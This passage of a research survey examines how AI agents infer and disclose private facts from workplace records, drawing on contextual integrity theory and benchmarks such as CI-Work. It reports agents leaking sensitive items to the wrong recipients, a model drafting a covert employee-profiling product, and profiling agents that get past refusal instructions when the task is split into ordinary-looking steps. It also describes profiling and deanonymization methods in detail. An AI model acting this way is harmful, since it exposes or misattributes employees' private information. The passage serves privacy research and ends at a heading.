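The invented norm would not have stopped the staffing agent, because it applies only to messages that contain health information. The messages the agent received contained rail fares, a parking request and calendar entries. The 2006 model does include computation rules, which Radics (2009) lists among its parts in the lecture slides *Privacy in Context*. Such a rule specifies that anyone who knows certain facts can work out another. But somebody has to write the rule beforehand, and nobody would write one to infer an illness from rail fares and a parking space, because that inference is usually wrong.

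Purpose is difficult for a different reason, which is that software cannot tell whether a statement such as purp(m, u), the later logic's expression for "the purpose of message m is u", is true. Datta and colleagues therefore use three values: true, false and unknown. Their audit program checks what the logs can settle and leaves the remaining conditions to a human auditor. With an agent, the auditor would have at least some evidence of purpose, because the agent starts from a written instruction, whereas a clerk who opens a file rarely records why.

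The 2006 framework also needs norms as an input, according to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a paper on enforcing contextual integrity in document search. An employer would therefore have to write norms for an archive it has never read.

### Which norms govern an inference

Information about an illness that nobody disclosed has no sender and no original setting, so it isn't obvious which norms apply to it. Nissenbaum's 2019 article addresses this problem using the metaphor of a food chain, in which facts higher up depend on facts lower down. One of her examples is a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person whose confession he heard had admitted to a murder. Another guest greets the priest and says that he was the first person to confess to him. Anyone who hears both remarks can identify the murderer, although each reveals little by itself.

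Companies that analyse personal data have tended to assume that the norms for the facts they hold also apply to what they infer from them. A firm that properly holds someone's weight and step count may then apply the same norms to its prediction of heart disease. Nissenbaum thinks common sense supports applying the norms for the inferred fact to the original data instead, so if buying vitamins reveals a pregnancy, perhaps shops should handle records of vitamin purchases as carefully as news of a pregnancy.

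She accepts neither as a general rule. In her view, how someone derived a fact does not determine whether they may pass it on or use it. She draws a comparison with fertiliser bombs, which nobody would defend on the ground that their ingredients are harmless. A society may also decide to restrict the ingredients once it knows what people make from them. In 2011, for example, the American government proposed a register of ammonium nitrate buyers. Social security numbers were similarly restricted after their role in identity fraud became clear.

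In the staffing example, this means that the workplace norms about illness also apply to an illness the agent infers. Suppose that in this workplace managers learn about an employee's illness only if the employee chooses to tell them. The agent has then bypassed that norm, and the lack of a sender is no longer puzzling, because it is what makes the flow a breach. This seems right, and it should work equally well for pregnancy, debt or a job search, which all have familiar names and fairly settled norms.

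The theory works less well for conclusions that have no established name. Data brokers sort people into invented groups such as "rural everlasting", meaning older, less educated people of low net worth in the countryside. Nissenbaum wants these labels scrutinised as closely as an inference of heart disease, but since no norm covers them, the analyst has to go straight to the evaluation. She also notes that machine learning can single people out without using any concept at all, but leaves that case aside as too speculative. A staffing agent could rank the employee low because their records resemble those of people who left earlier projects, without representing "illness" anywhere an auditor could find it.

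It is also unclear whether any information flowed. If the agent sends the manager only a list of names, information about the illness has reached another party only if the agent counts as one. If the agent is just the employer's tool, the information never left the employer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the inference itself as the flow. In its example, a lender's agent classifies a borrower by sex from her name. It argues that under India's data protection act this is also processing for a purpose she was never told about. The country's data protection board has not yet considered that position. The legal argument is stronger than the claim about flow, because the law covers processing whether or not a second party receives anything. Both require the inference to be explicit enough for someone to find, as the work concedes.

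The theory's largest gap is that an analyst can look up the norms for health information only after learning that health is the subject, and by then the agent has already drawn the inference. Nissenbaum once believed that monitoring flows case by case would protect privacy well enough. By 2019 she considered it "untenable" to wait for clear breaches to surface, and said that she had no clear set of recommendations. She instead offered principles under which organisations should let others inspect how they derive information, answer for the results, and bear the burden of proving that they do no harm, including to people they classify wrongly. These principles would help an employee whom the agent mistakes for a patient when they were only visiting a parent in hospital.

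Nissenbaum's answer explains what was wrong with the inference, but preventing it takes a rule about where information comes from. For someone configuring an agent, a more useful part of the article may be its footnote on "origin", a construct Nissenbaum and three colleagues were working on to supplement the type of information where type no longer gives enough protection. Origin is often easy to record in a document store, since a travel claim, for example, comes from the expenses system. This supports keeping expense records out of staffing searches, a safeguard that doesn't require anyone to foresee that rail fares might suggest an illness.

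### What each idea catches

*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) notes that the legal concept of purpose "does not map perfectly" onto the theory's actors, information types and transmission principles. Purpose limitation is better than contextual integrity at catching a new use of information by someone who already has it. Suppose an employee sends their line manager a sick note so that the manager can arrange cover, and a year later the manager's agent consults the note when suggesting bonuses. The manager already had the note and is still the employee's line manager, so only the use has changed, and none of the theory's five parameters covers use.

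One can include use in the transmission principle by saying that the employee sent the note on condition that it be used only to arrange cover. Anupam Datta, who helped develop the 2006 model, has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter. In 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded", mainly because a company can obtain data by buying the firm that holds it. Agents strengthen the case for a sixth parameter, since most of what an agent does with old files is a new use by people who already had access.

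Contextual integrity is better than purpose limitation at catching information that goes to the wrong recipient for the right purpose. An agent arranging cover for a sick colleague might tell the whole team the diagnosis. The purpose hasn't changed, so a lawyer would have to turn to another rule, such as data minimisation. The theory also works better for chat messages. When one employee tells another about a sister's divorce, the employer stores the message for no purpose more definite than letting staff talk to each other. The norm is much clearer, because people know what they may do with a friend's confidence.

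KC and colleagues describe a harm that they think a review of single steps will miss. In their example, a cancer survivor has a right under national law not to declare the old diagnosis to insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot about the fear that the cancer will return, and later uses the same chatbot to help fill in an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer, but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant a higher risk. KC and colleagues call a harm compositional if every step is lawful, every step is necessary to the outcome, and the whole chain breaks the norms of the original setting. They assume that each step in the example is lawful, which a regulator might well dispute. Still, no one company sees the whole chain, so a controller that tests its own purposes could easily miss the problem. The staffing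 decision is simpler, because one employer holds all the records.

Either approach can fail if someone describes the setting too broadly. Both let the travel claim through if the employer calls the context "employment" and the purpose "managing staff", but block it if the employer calls them "expenses" and "repayment". The law gives guidance on how specific a purpose must be, whereas the theory has no comparable rule for how finely to divide a workplace into contexts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI (2026)* adds that an agent may work in several contexts at once while carrying out one instruction, and reports disagreement over whether researchers should revise, supplement or replace the theory.

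### Objections to the theory

Some critics find the theory too ambiguous to yield definite answers, including the sociologist James Rule in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* (2019). In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis asks what would happen if judges had to apply it. Nissenbaum's followers liken a search engine to a public library, where readers expect confidentiality. But Diamantis had to show his driving licence when he took his son to get a library card, so by the same analogy Google could demand identification before every search. He also objects that the evaluation brings in freedom, efficiency, security and democracy without ranking them, which favours whichever side can afford better lawyers.

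Nissenbaum concedes that the relevant norms can be hard or even impossible to find when a practice is new, but replies that other accounts of privacy that rely on social norms do no better. Diamantis does not claim that any rival theory would do better overall. The objection is still serious for an employer, because there is no judge to decide between the parties, and the organisation that wants the agent will usually name the context and weigh the values itself.

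Another complaint is that the theory favours whatever people already do. Nissenbaum anticipated this in her 2004 article and allowed new practices to displace old norms after comparing their effects on, for example, harm, inequality and autonomy. She still starts with a presumption for the old norm because it probably reflects a settled compromise between many interests. That presumption protects employees when an agent arrives suddenly, but much less when the employer expands the agent's access gradually, first to calendars, then to expenses, then to chat. Diamantis argues that firms could shift norms this way, with each small step becoming the baseline for the next.

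Dormant files make this worse, because the theory has no obvious rule for choosing between the norms of 2021, when the employee filed the claim, and those of 2026, when the agent read it. Purpose limitation handles this better because the original purpose stays fixed. Later office habits may still affect what a court thinks employees could reasonably expect.

The idea of a settled compromise is also doubtful in workplaces, where employees did not negotiate most of the norms they work under. In some offices, it is normal for managers to ask around about who is ill. Nissenbaum acknowledges that critical theorists may call her picture naive, since practices often persist because they suit the powerful. She hopes that careful evaluation is as likely as any other method to expose "the tyranny of convention". That hope is reasonable when the evaluator is independent, but an employer evaluating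 its own agent has less reason to look for tyranny, and the theory doesn't require it to ask the staff.

### How language-model researchers use the theory

Many researchers now invoke contextual integrity when they build or test language models. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) checked nine such works against four tenets drawn from Nissenbaum's 2019 article. Seven of the nine described flows with all five parameters. Only one treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information; the others measured things like leaks of sensitive data, excess data or regulatory breaches. None used genuine norms, and none carried out or mentioned the final evaluation.

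The point about norms is the most contentious. The nine works took their standards from laws, from surveys and annotators, or from general instructions such as sharing as little as possible. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reply that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. People's preferences aren't a sufficient standard either. American doctors have to report certain diseases, and patients may dislike this even though it serves the purposes of healthcare. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that experts, officials and industry should deliberate about norms together, which would be hard for a team building a test for an agent to arrange.

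The fault of applying contextual integrity only in part isn't limited to computer scientists who study language models. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, find that quantitative studies of how people use technology also rarely apply the full framework. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) defends partial use on practical grounds, arguing that agents which follow the theory even in part can be more trustworthy in real tasks.

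Both sides have a point, depending on the agent's job. If an employer already knows that diagnoses should not reach the sales team, an agent that respects this norm is an improvement, even if its designers disagree with Walzer. But whether a staffing agent should read five-year-old travel claims at all is a question about a new practice. The theory's evaluation stage is meant to answer such questions, and all nine works left it out.

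## Experiments on what language models can infer from scattered text

Whether a staffing agent should read five-year-old travel claims depends partly on what it can learn from them. If a model can seldom infer an employee's illness from rail fares and a parking request, the main danger is a wrong guess, but if it usually can, employees also lose their privacy. Researchers have been testing such inferences since 2023, mostly using public posts and fictional people.

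### How weak clues add up

Suppose that 2% of an employer's staff have a serious illness, and that the agent finds three clues in one employee's files. People with the illness are 5 times likelier than others to have travel claims for the hospital town, 4 times likelier to have asked for a parking space near the entrance, and 6 times likelier to have recurring private calendar entries. (All these figures are invented.)

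Bayes' rule gives the probability of illness after each clue. It is easiest to apply to odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each clue multiplies the odds by its own factor if the clues are independent, meaning that among ill people, and separately among everyone else, having one clue doesn't change the chance of having the others.

```
before any clue:    0.02 / 0.98  = 0.020   →    2%
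travel claims:      0.020 × 5    = 0.102   →    9%
parking request:    0.102 × 4    = 0.408   →   29%
calendar entries:   0.408 × 6    = 2.449   →   71%
```

Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 2.449 give a probability of 2.449 / 3.449, or 71%. The strongest clue alone would raise the probability to only 11%.

Mistakes are still common at 71%. In a firm of 10,000 people, 200 would have the illness. If 120 of them showed all three clues, about 49 colleagues without the illness would too, and no one could tell the two groups apart from these records.

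The clues probably aren't independent, either. Any trip to the hospital town, such as a visit to a parent, can produce both a travel claim and a private calendar entry. If the calendar entries therefore only double the odds, the probability is 45%, and the employee is more likely to be well than ill. An agent that counted the three records as separate confirmations would still arrive at 71%. This mistake is easy to make because the records come from different systems and look like independent sources. For a rarer illness that affects 0.2% of staff, even three fully independent clues would give a probability of only 19%.

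A language model doesn't normally do this calculation. It can write a fluent explanation of how all three records fit an illness, but the explanation would read equally well whether the probability of illness was 19% or 71%. A manager who sees only a ranked list can't tell how uncertain the inference is.

### Reddit comments and GPT-4

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad test of how well off-the-shelf language models infer personal facts from text. They spent about 112 hours hand-labelling 520 public Reddit profiles, which contained 5,814 comments, for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then tested how well nine models could infer the same attributes from the comments alone.

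GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It scored 98% on sex, 86% on location, 78% on age and 63% on income. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 guesses Melbourne, where drivers make them. The researchers estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as the human labellers and took one 240th of the time.

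The test measured agreement with human readers. Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true, and the main results left out labels that the researchers doubted. If a user joked about being a pensioner and both the researchers and GPT-4 believed it, the model's answer counted as correct. The 85.5% therefore shows that a model could quickly and cheaply make inferences that a careful reader could already make, which is still a large change for practical obscurity.

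Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that removed places, names, dates, ages and similar details. GPT-4 still inferred location with 55% accuracy, down from 86%, although the tool was supposed to have deleted every mention of a place. The tool worked best on comments that stated a fact outright. On the cases that human readers had found hardest, accuracy across the attributes tested fell only from 69% to 62%. An employer that strips names and places from old mail should likewise expect that a model can still often infer personal details from what remains.

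### Agents that build profiles

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that finds its own material on the open web, whereas the researchers in the previous experiment chose the text. The agent starts with a person's name and affiliation, keeps a running profile, and uses its gaps to decide what to look for next.

They first tried it on 30 computer scientists who had consented, and checked every fact by hand:

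| Profiler | Facts per person | Facts correct | Time per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

A profile cost less than $3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at 93% accuracy over 96 facts, about seven statements per person would be false, and with GPT-4.1 about 21 would be. The human experts found far fewer facts and got nothing wrong.

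In a second experiment, 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations checked their own profiles, so it was a better test of accuracy than the Reddit study. The agent found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. One volunteer had posted from cafés near work, from another city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both. The agent worked out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, none of which appeared in any single post. The volunteer was shocked and confirmed that all of it was correct.

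The 92% and 93% accuracy figures cover both inferred facts and facts that a web page states outright, such as a job title, so they don't measure the accuracy of inferences like that one. The most common facts concerned people's accomplishments and online accounts. In the first experiment, average accuracy ranged from 52% to 100% across seventeen categories of information.

The defences that Chen and colleagues tried mostly failed. When they told the models to refuse privacy-invasive tasks, the models carried on at every stage of the work, except that GPT-4o stopped in 7% of cases at one stage. Google's research product, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused every request for a profile. The same model refused for only 3% of people when it worked inside the agent, which divides the job into steps that look like ordinary summarising and sorting. An office agent also works in ordinary-looking steps,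 so a general instruction not to profile staff may achieve little. Removing the sources worked better. The researchers used the agent's findings to help volunteers file erasure requests, and publishers took down the original pages.

Removing the sources of an inference requires knowing which ones matter. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a profiler that links each inference to the posts behind it. The profiler reads a person's posts one at a time, records the people, places and activities they mention as a network, and cites the relevant parts of the network when it guesses an attribute. In a test on 208 real Reddit users, using GPT-4o, it guessed age correctly 81% of the time and sex 89% of the time. The correct answers were taken from labels that users had attached to their own accounts.

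The model typically cited only about 3% of a user's posts for an inference. A model given only those posts still got the attribute right 52% of the time, compared with 8% for the same number of random posts. Removing the cited posts also reduced accuracy much more than removing random ones. An employer could use this method to find the few files that reveal personal information about someone, and to keep a record of inferences, which ordinary access logs lack. However, the employer would first have to build a detailed profile of everyone it wanted to protect. Removing the cited files might not be enough, because other files can contain the same clue.

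### Facts divided between several agents

An employer might try to prevent aggregation by giving each department its own agent, so that the expenses agent never sees the calendar. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests what happens when someone questions several such agents in turn. In one of its 119 invented scenarios, one agent knows customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. A customer called John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, so the combined answers suggest that he is monitoring himself for one. The scenario is written so that this inference is correct, but a real customer might have bought them for someone else.

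The researchers also included harmless questions that needed answers from several agents, because an agent that refuses every question protects privacy but is useless. They compared several defences. In the simplest, each agent reasoned step by step about its own data. In another, each agent also estimated what the questioner already knew and was trying to find out. In a third, the agents pooled their records of past questions and voted on whether to answer, and a single objection blocked the answer. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmful inferences blocked and the second is the share of harmless tasks completed.

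| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning about own data | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Estimating the questioner's aims | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Pooled records and a vote | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

Voting gave a better balance than estimating aims for Qwen and Gemini, and about the same balance for GPT-5. But the agents still failed to complete about a third of the harmless tasks, which few offices would tolerate.

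The leaks may be less frequent in practice, because the researchers gave the questioner a correct plan for combining the answers. But in both of the stronger defences, the defending agents also received help, a list of the combinations of facts they had to protect. An employer would have to write that list itself. This kind of defence also needs separate agents. The staffing agent read all three records itself, so no other agent could object.

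Aggregation can also happen outside the organisation. *MosaicLeaks* tests whether somebody who sees only an agent's web searches can reconstruct private facts from the company files the agent is reading. With a small Qwen model, the observer learned at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Training the model to do the research well increased leakage. Adding a penalty for searches that revealed private information cut leakage to 6.5%, and accuracy on the research questions still rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. This suggests that many of the revealing searches were unnecessary. However, the company files were synthetic and the secrets were business figures such as a shop's online traffic, so the result is weak evidence about inferring an employee's health.

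### Naming the authors of anonymous text

Document stores also hold text that people wrote anonymously, such as comments in staff surveys and reports to a whistleblowing line. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify who wrote such text on the internet. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent a summary of what each user had written. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

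These people were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. A more realistic trial used partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of these identifications correct but could not fully verify them.

Lermen and colleagues then built a larger system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When they set it to answer only if it was confident enough for 99% of its answers to be right, it found the right account for 45% of the profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. They conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who write under pseudonyms.

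In that test, every person had a matching account. Often there is none to find, and this affects how far one can trust a match. The researchers give a formula for precision, the share of the system's answers that are right:

```
precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)
```

Here π is the share of people who have a match. TPR is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and FMR is the share whom it matches to the wrong account. FPIR is the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. Suppose TPR is 50%, and FMR and FPIR are both 2%. If everybody has a match, 96% of the matches the system proposes are right. If one person in ten has a match, 71% are right, and if one in a hundred does, only 20% are, even though the three rates haven't changed. As with the rare illness, when few people have a match, most of the errors come from the many who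 don't.

A system can compensate by answering only when its confidence is very high. The researchers calculate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find 9% of those who did, with 90% of its answers right. I would not rely on that estimate, because it requires the system to give a wrong name for no more than about one in a million of the people without a match, and the experiment included only 5,000 such people.

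Identification is easier inside a company than on a public forum in that there are far fewer candidates, and almost every anonymous survey comment was written by one of them. In the LinkedIn test, with 90% of its answers right, the system found 68% of accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. But a survey comment is much shorter than years of forum posts, so it gives the system less to match. When the researchers matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, they found 3% of those with one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more. A long account of particular meetings may therefore reveal who wrote it, though a one-line complaint about the canteen probably won't.

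### Newer models and subtler clues

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in *InferPriv*. They gave each model an invented user's records, three of which pointed to a sensitive fact such as diabetes, religion or financial distress. The model then answered a routine message about a hotel, a journey or a meal. A second model saw only the answer and guessed private facts about the sender. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers repeated the test without the three records and subtracted the second result from the first.

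The researchers counted only tasks that didn't require the sensitive fact. When instructed not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the fact, but the second model's first guess was still right in 21% of cases after the subtraction. A case counted if any of five answers gave the fact away. The figure was 15% for Sonnet 5.5, 13% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 33% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A request for a low-salt meal suggested high blood pressure, and a wish to be back before sundown on Friday suggested Judaism.

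The researchers also removed the names of the conditions from the records and left the surrounding details. Under the same instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol's output gave the fact away in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% when the names were left in. An employer therefore gains very little by deleting the word "diabetes" from an old expense claim if the claim still lists insulin and glucose monitors. However, those items are much stronger clues than a rail fare, and the model may have repeated them without inferring anything.

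### Wrong inferences and the people they concern

Huang and colleagues count how often the right fact appears among the guesses, but not how often the second model wrongly attributes a condition to someone. Most of this research has the same bias, because it is designed to show that secrets can leak.

Two studies show how much accuracy can vary. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) inferred facts about people from the advertisements they had seen and compared the results with those people's own answers. Gemini chose the right age band 41% of the time and the right political party 42% of the time. Always choosing the most common age band would have been right 21% of the time, so Gemini had clearly inferred something from the advertisements, but it was still wrong about most people. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), the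 quality of GPT-5.2's inferences varied by subject. Inferences about the languages people used got high scores in 90% of cases, compared with 67% for where they lived and 45% for their families.

Better models will make fewer reasoning mistakes, such as counting one hospital trip twice, but they cannot remove errors that come from the evidence itself. If the files support a 71% probability that someone is ill, even a perfect reasoner who declares everyone with the same evidence ill will be wrong in 29% of cases.

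If the agent correctly infers an illness, it exposes something the employee had kept private. It may also attribute an illness to an employee who doesn't have one, and checking the files wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every record in them is accurate. If the agent misidentifies the author of an anonymous complaint, the wrong person may be blamed for it. Mistakes can also spread, because if the agent saves a note that the employee has "limited availability for health reasons", the next agent to search the store will find the guess recorded as a fact.

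### From public posts to company mail

Nobody seems to have published a test of how accurately a language model infers private facts about employees from real company email. The obvious material is the Enron archive, the email of an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. But as Staab and colleagues point out, the archive generally lacks labels recording facts about the people in it, so researchers cannot check a model's guesses. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) uses the archive to test whether models reveal email addresses from it, which involves memory rather than inference. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes a general lack of real-world data for research on inferred attributes.

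*Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy and AI from leading conferences and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting chats from direct exposure. Less than 8% dealt with inference, leaks through agents or the aggregation of scattered facts.

Language models will readily design workplace systems that nobody has shown to be accurate. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a product to profile employees covertly. The product would predict resignations from emptier calendars and less contact with other teams, burnout from after-hours work, and formal complaints from signs of isolation. These signs can have other causes. An emptier calendar, for example, could equally mean that a project had ended.

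Models could do better or worse on company files than on Reddit. A company's records usually name people, so an agent can skip the difficult work of linking accounts, and they include expenses, absences and calendars, which forums don't have. But people write less about their private lives at work, and much of what they write is about someone else, so an agent could easily attribute a customer's illness to the employee who wrote the email about it.

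The profiling experiments also told the models to find out about people, whereas the manager in the staffing example asked only for a ranking. The experiments therefore don't show how often an agent would infer an illness without being asked. The closest evidence is from Huang and colleagues, who found that models brought sensitive records into hotel bookings and dinner plans that didn't need them. A proper test would need an employer willing to let an agent do ordinary tasks with its real files, and employees who agreed to check what the agent had concluded about them, as the volunteers in *Profiling for Pennies* did.

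## Experiments on whether agents withhold what a recipient should not see

In most of the profiling experiments, researchers told the model to find out about people. Other researchers gave an agent an ordinary task, such as updating a colleague on a project, left private material among the files it needed, and checked whether any of it ended up in the agent's message. Most of these researchers used contextual integrity as their standard, so whether a fact counted as private depended on who received it.

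The first tests, in 2024, gave models little or no chance to act. In ConfAIde, models answered questions and did tasks about who should learn what, and GPT-4 revealed private information in the wrong setting 39% of the time, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026). In CI-Bench, as *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) describes it, models judged whether disclosures in prepared emails and dialogues were appropriate. PrivacyLens added an action, such as sending an email. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, models' actions were quite different from their answers to questions about privacy. An employer therefore learns little about how a model will act by asking it whether it would pass on a colleague's diagnosis.

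### How CI-Work is built

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to office work. Each of its 125 tasks has a sender, a recipient and an errand. The tasks are divided equally among five directions of communication: upward to a superior, downward to staff, lateral between peers, diagonal across the organisation, and external, for example to a client. The researchers wrote 25 tasks by hand and generated the other 100 with Gemini 3 Pro, discarding implausible ones.

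For each task, GPT-5.2 wrote four essential items, which the recipient needs, and four sensitive items, which concern the same subject but should not reach that recipient. The model then classified all eight without seeing the intended labels and rewrote any it misclassified.

In one task, a manager asks the agent to send an engineer called Ethan a Slack message about problems in his recent code. The agent has to look through the manager's email, chat and notes. If it is careless, it could also reveal to Ethan that the manager is thinking of delaying his promotion.

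The mailboxes are simulated. When the agent searches, a language model writes the emails or meeting transcripts that the search returns, and it may mix a sensitive item with harmless text, as real documents do. After the agent sends its message, GPT-5.2 judges, for each of the eight items, whether the message disclosed it.

Suppose an agent completes four tasks with these results:

| Task | Essential items conveyed | Sensitive items disclosed |
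| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 14 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

The leakage rate is the share of sensitive items disclosed, here 4 of 16, or 25%. The violation rate is the share of tasks in which the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item, here 2 of 4, or 50%. The conveyance rate is the share of essential items that reached the recipient, here 14 of 16, or 87.5%. It is needed because an agent that never sent anything would have perfect leakage and violation rates of 0%.

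### What nine models disclosed

Violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. These are the averages for five of the nine models:

| Model | Leakage | Violation | Conveyance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations, but it also conveyed only about half of what recipients needed, so it avoided some violations just by saying less. Across models and directions, conveying more of what recipients needed tended to go with more violations, but the correlation was moderate (0.39). When GPT-4.1 wrote to people outside the company, it conveyed over 99% of the essential items and broke a norm in only 8% of tasks.

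Agents did worst when reporting upward. Across the nine models, the average violation rate was 40% upward, 36% between peers, 30% diagonally, 23% externally and 21% downward. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models roughly distinguish ranks within the company, and insiders from outsiders. If so, the models seem to apply a rule that superiors may know more, which is often wrong for personal matters. An employee may mind their manager learning of an illness much more than they would mind a client learning of it. Each direction had only 25 tasks, so a single task shifts a model's rate by four percentage points, but the gap between upward and downward was statistically significant.

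Three office workers checked a fifth of the tasks. They agreed with the labels "essential" and "sensitive" 82.5% to 95% of the time and with one another 81% to 88.5% of the time, so the labels were about as reliable as another worker's judgement. They also checked the judge, which matched their majority view on 88% of items. In 38 of the 43 disagreements, the majority saw a disclosure that the judge had missed, so the true leakage rates are probably somewhat higher than the published ones.

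Many of the sensitive items, however, are not personal data. Legal records make up 22.4% of them and financial and commercial records 13.8%, compared with 15.6% for personnel records. An agent that reveals the lowest price a company would accept embarrasses the company but does not necessarily breach anyone's privacy.

### Larger archives and more demanding users

Fu and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5 had to read. As they raised the number of items of each kind from one to twelve, conveyance fell and the violation rate rose steadily, even though GPT-5 disclosed a smaller share of the sensitive items. Violations rose partly because each additional sensitive item is another chance to break a norm. An agent that disclosed each sensitive item with an independent probability of 5% would break a norm in 5% of tasks with one such item and in 46% of tasks with twelve. Longer documents increased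 conveyance, leakage and violations. Both trends are a concern for an employer with fifteen years of mail, though an agent there would not retrieve twelve sensitive items for every task.

The researchers then changed the user's instructions. Asking the agent to be thorough and concrete raised the violation rate substantially. When users listed relevant sources without first checking them for sensitive content, the rate nearly doubled and conveyance fell slightly. But in the published example of such an instruction, the manager also tells the agent to mention the possible delay to Ethan's promotion and an HR case about his behaviour. An agent that obeys has followed a bad instruction, which is a different failure from misjudging what Ethan should see. The doubling may therefore overstate the risk of only listing unchecked sources.

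Repeated use also adds to the risk. In CIMemories, a 2025 test, models hold a fictional person's profile and write messages for many purposes. According to results quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. Different runs leaked different facts, so an employer that sees no leak in one run has learned little about the next.

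Long conversations can have a similar effect. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) extended CIMemories to 4,410 pairings in which two agents, each with its own profile, talk to each other. The increase was largest for a small Qwen reasoning model, which disclosed about 1.6% of inappropriate facts in one turn and roughly triple that, 4.9%, in six. A larger Qwen reasoning model leaked about as much in one turn as in six, and a Llama model leaked 1.4 times as much in six turns as in one.

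### Whether larger models do better

Researchers disagree about whether larger models leak less. Fu and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT-4.1 and found that the larger ones both conveyed more and leaked more. They note that CIMemories, by contrast, found fewer violations from larger models.

The difference may come from the material the models had to read, which is about eighteen times as long in CI-Work as in CIMemories. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models overlook sensitive details in long, untidy documents and so withhold them by accident. The facts in CIMemories are short and hard to miss, so withholding them depends more on the model's judgement. If so, both results could be right, and the one from CI-Work would better reflect a real document store.

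*Loose Lips* supports a third view, that leakage depends on how much a model tells the other party. Sharma and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, but they define capable models as those that share more of the facts the task requires. Their two smallest Qwen models leaked 3.6% and 4.0% of the inappropriate facts, compared with 2.9% for a Qwen model about seven times their size. The smaller models also shared slightly more of the necessary facts. The larger Llama model leaked more than the smaller one, and it also shared more of the necessary facts.

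Sharma and colleagues call this link a structural feature of current agents, which looks too strong given the results in *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026). Goel and Gurevych tested fifteen agents on errands in a simulated set of personal apps. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything it should have in 81% of scenarios and leaked in 14%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it should have in 97% and leaked in 98%. Opus was still less complete, but an 84-point difference in leakage between two capable models suggests that training matters far more than size.

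Goel and Gurevych also show that refusals can lower an agent's measured leak rate. GPT-5.4 leaked in 19% of all scenarios, but it declined to act in 42%. It leaked in 32% of the scenarios it attempted.

### Models released since mid-2026

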